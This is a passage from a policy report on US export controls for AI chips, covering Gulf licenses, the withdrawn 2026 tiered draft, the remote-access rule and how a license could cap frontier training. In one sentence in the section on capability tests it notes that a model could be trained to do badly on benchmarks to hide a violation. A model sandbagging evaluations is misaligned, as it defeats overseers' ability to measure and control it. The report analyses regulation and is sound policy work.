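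A restriction on training would matter for a sale of this size. A GB300 processor does 16-bit arithmetic roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40 percent of peak speed, 35,000 of them in one cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. But the public statements don't say whether either company may train a frontier model or has to report its training runs.

The press has reported two other terms. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* says that licenses for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, required the United Arab Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Commerce has confirmed that both Gulf countries agreed to invest in the United States, but it has apparently not confirmed this ratio. Alper and Nellis saw a government document stating that Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government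 assurances to buy advanced chips. The investment term doesn't restrict how anyone uses the chips, but the assurances might, depending on what Saudi Arabia promised.

### The March 2026 draft

In early 2026 Commerce officials tried to turn this approach into a general rule. The terms of their draft are known only from press reports. According to Alper and Nellis, almost all foreign buyers, including those in allied countries, could have needed a license, and the requirements increased with the number of chips.

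A buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could qualify for an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that prevented the chips from linking with others to form a cluster. A company seeking up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government. Installations of up to 200,000 could require visits from US export control officials, and for 200,000 or more the United States might demand investment in American data centers or security guarantees. Tom's Hardware reported similar tiers, counted in GB300s. It said buyers in the middle tier would have to get approval before applying for a license, disclose their business activities, be open about their operations and possibly accept inspections.

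The requirement for software that prevented clustering was the term most relevant to training. A thousand GB300s would need more than three years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so a single small purchase posed little risk. The danger is that a buyer could obtain many small shipments, perhaps through different companies, and connect them, which the software was presumably meant to stop. It would not have prevented anyone from training a small model, and the reports don't explain how officials would know whether the buyer kept it running.

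None of the reported terms for the larger tiers mentions a limit on training. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described the draft as giving Washington broad control over whether other countries could build facilities for training and running models. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help keep chips from reaching China, but he worried that Washington would use worldwide license requirements as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules based on the Gulf deals, but it did not confirm the details and denied that it would return to the Diffusion Rule.

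Commerce sent the draft rule to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on March 13, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) found no explanation on the government website that recorded the withdrawal. An official told reporters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft," which left open the possibility of reviving it. Three days after the withdrawal, Commerce invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

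| Instrument | Date | What it restricts | Who must report what | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User program | October 2024 | Access for parties of concern; the approval letter may cap their computing power | Data center reports chips, use and customers to BIS twice a year | Final rule; the Diffusion Rule revised it, and undoing that rule would restore the original terms |
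| AI Diffusion Rule (chips and data centers) | January 2025 | Number of chips by country and company; renting chips to outsiders for frontier training | Buyers certify once; validated data centers report chips twice a year, and some also list customers | BIS announced its rescission in May 2025, before compliance was due |
| BIS guidance on training | May 2025 | Chips or support for training, with knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | No regular reports; sellers should collect certifications | Guidance with no expiry date |
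| Licenses for G42 and Humain | November 2025 | Confirmed: up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each, with security terms. Press reports: matching investment by the Emirates, Saudi assurances | Both companies report to the US government; the content is not public | Approved; full terms unpublished |
| Tiered licensing draft | March 2026 | Press reports only: clustering of small installations, and larger sales without assurances, visits or investment | Exporters monitor small installations; larger buyers disclose their activities | Withdrawn on March 13, 2026 |

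### Licenses that outsiders cannot read

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, generally requires the Commerce Department to keep licenses and license applications confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can ask to see them. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a license file may name a data center's customers or describe its physical security.

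But the secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the G42 and Humain licenses ban frontier training, allow it with reports to BIS, or don't mention it. If they do ban it, researchers can't check whether the ban defines frontier training clearly, whether an inspector could detect a violation, or whether BIS later relaxed it. Only the government that approved the sales and the companies that profit from them can describe compliance.

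The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the security and reporting requirements as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. BIS could do this without opening the license files by following the example of the 1990s supercomputer controls. Anyone could read and criticize the 36 possible conditions in those controls without knowing which ones a particular weather center had accepted. A similar list for AI chips could give the exact wording of any limit on training and of the reports required of data centers.

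## How do the rules stop licensees from serving prohibited customers?

A data center operator can keep its chips in the approved building and still let a prohibited company use them over the internet. BIS issued two rules about this in 2026. The first, in January, allows chips such as Nvidia's H200 into data centers in China if the operators prevent military users and certain other parties from using them. The second took effect on November 19 and covers data centers anywhere outside the United States. It requires a license if they provide a lot of computing power to companies from restricted countries, even ones with no military connection.

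### H200s in China

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips, but only for shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse. It also presumes refusal if a factory in Taiwan wants to ship the chips directly to China, so they have to pass through the United States first.

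The independent laboratory that tests samples of the chips must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It checks that the chips' speed, memory and connections to other chips stay within the figures in the application. This testing does not affect who uses the chips afterwards.

To keep out prohibited customers, BIS relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the data center finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the chips. The exporter must get a description of these checks from the data center and send it to BIS. The checks must exclude military and military-intelligence users, companies on the Entity List and certain sanctioned parties.

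For a data center in China, the list of remote users in the application should include nearly every customer. However, the list describes the customers expected when the application is filed, and the published certifications don't require anyone to update it. BIS could require updates as a license condition.

If the data center rents out its chips, the restrictions extend to the models that customers train on them. The exporter has to verify that, unless BIS agrees, neither the operator nor its customers will pass the model weights to users not disclosed in the license application. The operator and its customers also may not give an excluded party, such as an army unit, remote access to a model trained on the chips. So a Chinese developer that rented H200s would apparently need BIS's permission to publish its model's weights.

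The weak point is that a company in China has to carry out the checks. A data center in Shanghai would have to find out whether a local software company works for the army. A customer that does has good reason to hide it, and Chinese law may forbid the data center from telling the US government. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it doesn't specify the methods.

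### The threshold for remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, as data centers in those countries sold computing power to Chinese customers.

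The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the bureau considered public comments. It uses "Super Intelligence," or "SI," where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence," because a presidential order changed the term. The new term does not refer to a more powerful kind of AI.

The rule adds a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center outside the United States if:

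- the data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power;
- the access is "to or for" restricted-country companies; and
- the exporter knows this at the time of the transaction.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s are enough to exceed the threshold, as are four of Nvidia's GB300 racks with 72 processors each. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in the middle group of countries order each year without a license. 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

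TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once. Read literally, the rule covers a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week but not one that rents 700 for two years, even though the second company would get about 90 times as much computation.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings. They must add up the computing power that companies from restricted countries can use across "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network so that they work as one. For example, a cloud company that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Dublin, as part of one pool, has to count 800. But if the customer rents 400 from each of two unrelated cloud companies, those companies might not know about each other's rentals.

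Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator has to add up the chips that different customers rent. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data center, each is far below the threshold, but together they are above it.

The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS said it would. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule also removed the validated end user program for data centers instead of returning it to its October 2024 form. That ended the program's twice-yearly reports on how data centers used their computing power. BIS now relies mainly on what sellers and operators find out about customers instead.

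A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so it also applies to an American cloud company's data centers abroad.

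### What sellers and operators have to find out

Section 744.24 covers computing power that reaches a restricted-country company indirectly. BIS gives the example, quoted by Holland & Knight, of a data center customer that is not from a restricted country but trains models for a company that is, takes part in such training, or provides models to that company. If a startup in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to run a customer-service model, and a Chinese airline is one of the businesses using it, the startup may be "providing" a model to a restricted-country company. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would then count towards the threshold, or only the few that serve the airline.

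Operators also have to watch for changes in how customers use the chips, because BIS treats such a change as a transfer (in-country) even if the chips never move. For example, a data center in Japan that bought its chips for local customers needs a license if it later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, even if it took no part in the original export. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient of this duty in writing, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

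The rule also makes it riskier for a seller to know little about its customer. BIS expects the seller to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the data center's own KYC checks. If the data center refuses or is "unable to provide" enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data center could be "unable" because its national law forbids it to disclose its customers.

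This presumption gives operators a strong reason to cooperate, because one that hides its customers may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. It has less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants, since the seller's knowledge matters only at the time of a transaction.

The checks must also establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs," such as moving a Chinese company's AI business into a new firm in Singapore. The ownership check is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. However, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement itself as covering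 companies that restricted-country owners control. A cautious operator might therefore treat a Singaporean firm with a controlling Chinese investor as restricted, even if it is really headquartered in Singapore.

Data centers that were already serving restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule must get a license within 90 days to keep serving them or "face future export restrictions." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027, and notes that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS does not define. WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

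### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system ranks products for an online shopper or chooses the next video for someone using a social media app. BIS exempts computing power that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems" because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore, without a license, rent thousands of chips abroad for its product suggestions.

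To qualify, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. According to Katten, the supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made.

Unlike the rest of section 744.24, the exemption depends on what the chips compute. Suppose the retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Japan and the supplier reports that they run a recommender system. At night, when few people are shopping, the retailer could use the same chips to train a language model. The supplier would not see this. The operator would see only that the chips were busy, unless it inspected the software or could recognize the work from measurements.

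Knowing that the chips were training a model would not show whether the exemption applied either, because companies have to train recommender systems too. Some of these systems use the same kinds of neural network as language models. An inspector would need to know what the model was for, but the retailer might not want to show anyone its ranking software or its shoppers' data. The exemption therefore creates the same verification problem as a ban on training, and so far BIS addresses it mainly with paperwork.

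The exemption lifts the license requirement for recommender systems, but Katten also found that the preamble, BIS's introduction to the rule, is inconsistent about it. One passage lets operators keep serving these systems for only 90 days before they need a license, while another confirms the exemption without a time limit. Courts generally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, so the exemption probably stands, but Katten advises companies to confirm this before relying on it.

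### Can BIS regulate rented computing?

The EAR control goods, software and technology, and an operator that rents out a chip keeps all three. BIS therefore advised companies in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this position in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

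BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority by extending export controls to the use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. If the Senate does not pass it before a new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale sees BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it lacked the authority, and questions whether current law supports every part of the rule.

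BIS's case is probably strongest for new shipments. Sending chips to a data center that will rent them to a Chinese company is an export, and BIS has long restricted exports based on their end use. The case is weaker for chips already in place, because BIS has to argue that renting them to a different customer is a transfer even though the same operator keeps them in the same racks. The case for the 90-day deadline looks weaker still because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS does not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing its existing services.

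The dispute over what the rule already covered may matter more to companies that have already rented out chips. Since October 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a license to ship advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. BIS says in the November preamble that this requirement always covered more than chips delivered to such a company. It reads "for an entity" to include cases in which the company paid for the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data center's computing power. BIS urges anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

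Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable," and the National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. BIS's May 2025 guidance on training also counts against the agency's reading, because the guidance tied the license requirement to a known weapons or military-intelligence use. If a license had already been necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS would probably have said so in that guidance.

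On the other hand, the guidance was not presented as a complete list of license requirements, and "for an entity" is a broad phrase. A data center built almost entirely to serve one Chinese company fits it reasonably well. But companies had little warning of the 50 percent test, which is a problem for BIS.

The table shows how the rules, as BIS reads them, apply to a Chinese company with no connection to weapons or the military if that company is the data center's only restricted-country customer.

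| What the company does | Does anyone need a US license? |
|---|---|
| Buys H200s for a data center in China | Yes; BIS decides case by case if the exporter makes the certifications |
| Buys H200s for its own data center in Germany | Yes; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Rents 800 H100s, a tenth of a German data center | Yes, under section 744.24; BIS decides case by case |
| Rents 500 H100s, a tenth of a German data center | No |
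| Rents 500 H100s, most of a German data center | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
| Rents 2,000 H100s, a tenth of a German data center, only to recommend products | Apparently not, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Texas | Not under these rules |

The last row follows from the EAR's definitions. Chips in Texas have not left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the November rule does not cover them. A Chinese company that loses its data center in Malaysia could in principle rent the same chips from an American cloud company in the United States. US authorities could inspect those machines, but the rule would not require the American operator to check who the company is.

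### The arguments over the new duties

BIS calls the November rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. Companies from restricted countries already needed a license to receive advanced chips in any country, so letting them rent the same chips freely would undermine that requirement. BIS also says large amounts of computing power could help these companies train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It threatens import restrictions, new license requirements and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

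BIS did not write the rule by itself. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Law firms that advise chip companies and data centers object mainly to the cost and uncertainty of compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and new contracts that require those customers to disclose their own customers. It also criticizes BIS for setting a short deadline without defining "significant volume." WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's limit on small orders would have.

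The complaint about measurement seems overstated for direct customers, because an operator that bills for its chips already knows how many each customer rents. The complaint about customers' customers is more serious. A cloud company can ask the startup in Singapore for its ownership records, but it can't easily learn about every business that uses the startup's model. If it asks for a full list, the startup may refuse to disclose its clients or may rent from a competitor that asks for less information.

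Katten recommends that operators ask customers whether they will train models, ban resale to restricted-country companies by contract, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. These steps would give an operator a defense if BIS later questioned it, and would probably deter companies with a reputation to protect. They would do less against a front company willing to lie about its owners, since the operator would be checking documents the customer supplied.

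As a way to stop frontier training, the rule is both too broad and too narrow. It restricts a Chinese bank that rents 1,000 chips only to run a finished model, but not a company from an unrestricted country that trains the world's largest model for itself. But BIS does not have to define frontier training, and nobody has to work out what the chips are computing, except under the recommender exemption.

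BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how to add up computing power across sites. BIS could revise either afterwards. But the comment period does not postpone compliance, so operators with existing Chinese customers may have to seek licenses before they know whether the threshold will change.

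## What would a license condition have to say to ban frontier training?

The November 2026 rule is based on chip counts, so BIS never had to define frontier training. A license condition that banned such training but allowed other uses would need a definition that a licensee can apply before a run and an inspector can apply afterwards. It would also have to specify which computation counts, who is responsible for a customer's run, and what happens after a breach.

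### How much training the existing limits allow

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to complete training runs of three sizes that appear in laws or proposals.

| H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 (12 million TPP) | 1.1 years | 10.6 years | 106 years |
| 5,000 | 59 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
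| 20,000 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |

In a year, 758 H100s deliver about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Such figures depend on the assumed utilization and number format. At 30 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need 39 days for 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 percent, 23 days. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers, if a developer could do it, would take about half the time. A license condition based on the number of operations should specify whether a low-precision operation counts in full.

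Developers of the most capable models rarely publish how much computation they used. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they typically use more than 100,000 H100s, which would deliver about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. O'Gara and colleagues also found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would exceed 3 × 10^27 FLOP, though this projection could be wrong by a large factor.

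By this measure, the only US rule to restrict training by the size of the run was the AI Diffusion Rule's certification, with a threshold of 10^26. That was close to the frontier in January 2025 and is probably well below it now. The November rule's limit of 12 million TPP restricts far smaller work, as did the Diffusion Rule's limit on small orders. The May 2025 guidance applies to training of any size if the seller knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

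### A fixed threshold

The simplest ban would set a maximum number of operations for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a specified threshold. These thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the lowest in seven hours and the highest in almost ten months.

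Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, the caps equal the peak speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. An inspector can check such a cap by counting chips. But 10,000 H100s running all year would still perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a license that caps speed also has to cap total computation.

A fixed threshold loses its effect as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose that each year they need only 1/g as much computation to reach the same level of performance. After t years, a model that once took C₀ operations takes C₀ / g^t. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

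| Rate of progress | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The data end in 2023, so they don't rule out a faster rate since then.

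A company with 758 H100s would need more than ten years to train a 10^26 FLOP model with today's methods. With the methods of two years from now, it could match that model in 14 months if methods improve at the slower of these rates, or in three and a half months at the faster one. The November threshold is far below the compute used in frontier training today, but a low threshold stays effective for longer if the aim is to deny a company today's frontier capabilities for several years.

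### A moving threshold or a capability test

The government has to decide what the ban is for before it decides how the threshold should change over time. If the goal is to keep a particular capability out of a licensee's reach, such as skill at designing pathogens, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. It has to rise as the best developers use more compute if the goal is instead to keep licensees a generation behind them. At fourfold annual growth, a threshold fixed at the size of today's largest training runs would be a sixteenth of the size of the largest runs in two years, and the ban would then cover many unremarkable models.

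BIS could publish a new figure each year and write the license to refer to it. In fairness to the licensee, the figure in force when a run begins should apply throughout, since a run can last for months and a developer can't undo computation already performed. To set a rising figure, BIS would have to learn from American developers how large the biggest runs are.

A capability test would define the prohibited model by what it can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best ones on a wide range of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. These definitions stay current as AI improves, without anyone having to revise a number.

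Capability tests work poorly as a ban on training, because nobody can measure a model's performance until it is at least partly trained. A licensee could start a run in good faith and discover three months later that it had produced a prohibited model. It could also hide a violation by training the model to do badly on the benchmarks, or by publishing no results. A capability test is more useful for deciding what happens to a finished model, for example whether its weights may leave the data center.

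### The dispute over compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds point out that very few developers reach them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so everyone else avoids the regulatory burden. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring training computation, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that companies operating the data centers may be able to verify it. The last two advantages matter especially for an export license because it binds a data center operator, which needs to know beforehand what it may do.

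The same report also finds serious weaknesses in compute thresholds. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of computation. More efficient algorithms may force governments to update the threshold very often. The size of a run is also a poor guide to risk because it ignores how people will distribute and use the model. A model trained on biological data with far less than 10^26 FLOP could be more dangerous than a much larger language model used mostly to write advertisements. One reply is that a license doesn't have to cover every danger. BIS could restrict biological models by their purpose and use the compute threshold only for general ones.

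A second objection is that developers can get around the threshold. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 review, cites Pistillo and Villalobos for four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model runs (inference). Careful counting rules can deal with much of the first three methods but not the fourth, because that computation happens after training has ended. *Beyond Training* also finds that every existing regime applies its threshold to training and none to inference.

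The third objection is that no regulator has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used for training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules of this kind rely on figures that developers report themselves. An export license has an advantage because it can make access for inspectors a condition of getting the chips.

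Both *Beyond Training* and the California report conclude that compute thresholds work best as a first filter, to find the few models that deserve a closer look. This gives only limited support for a ban, which would stop anyone from building a harmless model that crossed the threshold, whereas a filter would only require its developer to fill in some forms. A sensible license would therefore require the licensee to report its plans above one threshold and prohibit training above a second, higher one. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* have this structure, with regulation from 10^25 FLOP and prohibition above 10^27.

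### Which computation counts

If a license counted only pretraining, a developer could stop pretraining at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and do the rest of the work in reinforcement learning. The first chapter's example, a model with 400 billion parameters, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Suppose the model then generates attempts totaling 20 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on all of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on them takes 6, or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With pretraining, the total is 10^26 FLOP, almost three times the pretraining figure. If the license didn't count the compute used to generate the attempts, the total would be 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under a threshold of 10^26.

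Counting the attempts makes sense because the developer generates them only to improve the model. The same reasoning applies to synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. But generating either one is inference, and an operator that sees a customer running a model can't easily tell whether the output goes to users or into a training set. The license therefore has to require the customer to disclose which it is.

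Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, is harder to handle because much of the new model's ability comes from computation that someone else performed earlier. If the license counted all of that computation, a small company could break the ban by training a customer-service model on a leading chatbot's outputs, even with a few dozen chips. But a developer could obtain some of a frontier model's abilities with little computation of its own if the license counted none of it. The least bad option may be to count the operations that generate the training data but not the stronger model's own training, unless the developer or an affiliate trained that model.

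Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. If the compute total includes the original training, nobody could fine-tune an open model that had taken more than 10^26 FLOP, even to adjust its tone. If it doesn't, a licensee could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to the best open model. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban any training above 10^23 FLOP on an already trained model. A hundred H100s can do that much training in 29 days, so this cap would stop fairly ordinary commercial work. The repealed US control on model weights had its own rules for synthetic data and published models, which the next chapter covers.

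### Adding up sites and runs

A threshold for each data center would be easy to evade. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Twenty such sites could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if the connections between them caused no delay. They would cause some, but a developer trying to avoid a ban might accept it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

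According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. If distributed training makes it possible to build dangerous models without such clusters, the paper suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assign that search to intelligence agencies. A license could include the first two measures, but a data center operator cannot promise the last two.

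The November rule counts linked data centers together only if they share resources and work as one. A developer could avoid this by training a model for, say, three months in one country, then copying the weights to an unconnected data center in another country and continuing there. The count should therefore include every operation that contributed to the model's current weights or any earlier version of them, wherever it took place.

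The count also has to cover the whole corporate group, or a developer could divide the work among subsidiaries. The Export Administration Regulations' repealed limits on cloud companies' foreign data centers applied to the combined chips of a company and all its parents and subsidiaries, and a training ban could group customers the same way.

### Tenants, records and penalties

Most large data centers rent chips to tenants, who decide what to run. BIS can apply a license condition to the operator, but making every tenant a party to the license would be impractical. So the operator would have to ban frontier training in its rental contracts and reserve the right to question tenants and cut off any that break the ban.

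The license then has to say when the operator is liable. If the operator is liable for every prohibited run on its chips, even one it could not have discovered, careful companies may refuse to buy the chips or rent them out. An operator liable only for runs it actually knew about will avoid finding out about them. The EAR's definition of knowledge falls between these two standards because it includes being aware that a prohibited run is highly probable. A license can go further by requiring specific checks and making failure to do them a breach in itself.

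The customer checks in the November rule don't show how much computation each customer used. For a training ban, the operator would also need to record each customer's chip-hours, when it used them, and the largest number of chips it connected for one job.

Requiring more records can intrude on customers' privacy. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers collect identity details from foreign customers, log the internet address and time of each access, and report large training runs that could help with cyberattacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the proposal conflicted with good practice on limiting data collection and partly with American privacy law. A license can avoid some of the problem by requiring only totals, since an inspector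 can add up a tenant's chip-hours without seeing its prompts or source code.

The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, and prison for willful violations. But a fine can be difficult to collect from a foreign operator, and it doesn't stop the operator from using the prohibited model. The license should therefore specify what happens to the model's weights after a violation. It should also specify whether the operator can still buy chips, spare parts and support, because the United States can withhold these most easily.

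### A specimen clause

The following clause is hypothetical, and its thresholds are examples. Reporting begins at seven million H100-hours, which is about 10^25 FLOP, or what 800 H100s deliver in a year.

> 1. The licensee shall not use the chips, or knowingly let anyone else use them, for any part of a model's training if that training takes more than 10^26 operations in total, or more than any other limit BIS had published when the training began.
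> 2. The total includes all training of the model and its earlier versions, by anyone, on any chips, in any country. It includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, and running models to produce attempts or training data. Low-precision operations count in full.
> 3. If an unaffiliated developer published the weights of the starting model, a customer and its affiliates may add up to 10^25 operations even if the total then exceeds the limit. A starting model whose total is unknown counts as exceeding it.
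> 4. Before a customer and its affiliates use more than 7 million H100-hours, or the equivalent in other chips, in any 12 months, the licensee shall obtain their signed statement of the planned work, any starting model and all other sites involved. It shall send the statement to BIS.
> 5. The licensee shall include these terms in every customer's contract. It acts "knowingly" if it had reason to know of the prohibited training or failed to obtain the statement.
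> 6. For five years, the licensee shall keep records of each customer's chip-hours, dates of use and largest number of connected chips.
> 7. On learning of a breach, the licensee shall stop the work, inform BIS within 72 hours, and hold the weights without using, copying or deleting them until BIS decides what to do with them. BIS may suspend further shipments to the licensee and its affiliates.

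### Three hard cases

In the first case, a tenant spends 180 days fine-tuning an open model on 2,000 H100s. The model's original developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the tenant may add no more than 10^25. It reaches that limit on day 146 and has to stop. If the original developer had used only 3.6 × 10^25, the tenant could have added 6.4 × 10^25 and would have finished well under the limit. The limit is clear in both situations, but a group of supposedly unrelated tenants could still evade the clause if each added 10^25 FLOP and published the result for the next to continue. BIS would have to prove that they were working together.

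The second case is a run split between two countries. A developer rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and 10,000 in the United Arab Emirates for 176 days, and performs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each. Neither half exceeds the limit, but together they reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which the clause prohibits. Each operator has to send BIS a statement, because each half takes about 42 million H100-hours. If both licenses contain the clause and the developer names both sites truthfully, BIS can match the statements before the run begins. If the Emirati data center used Chinese chips instead, it would have no US license, and BIS would receive only the Malaysian operator's statement. The Malaysian operator would then be in breach only if it had reason to know about the other half.

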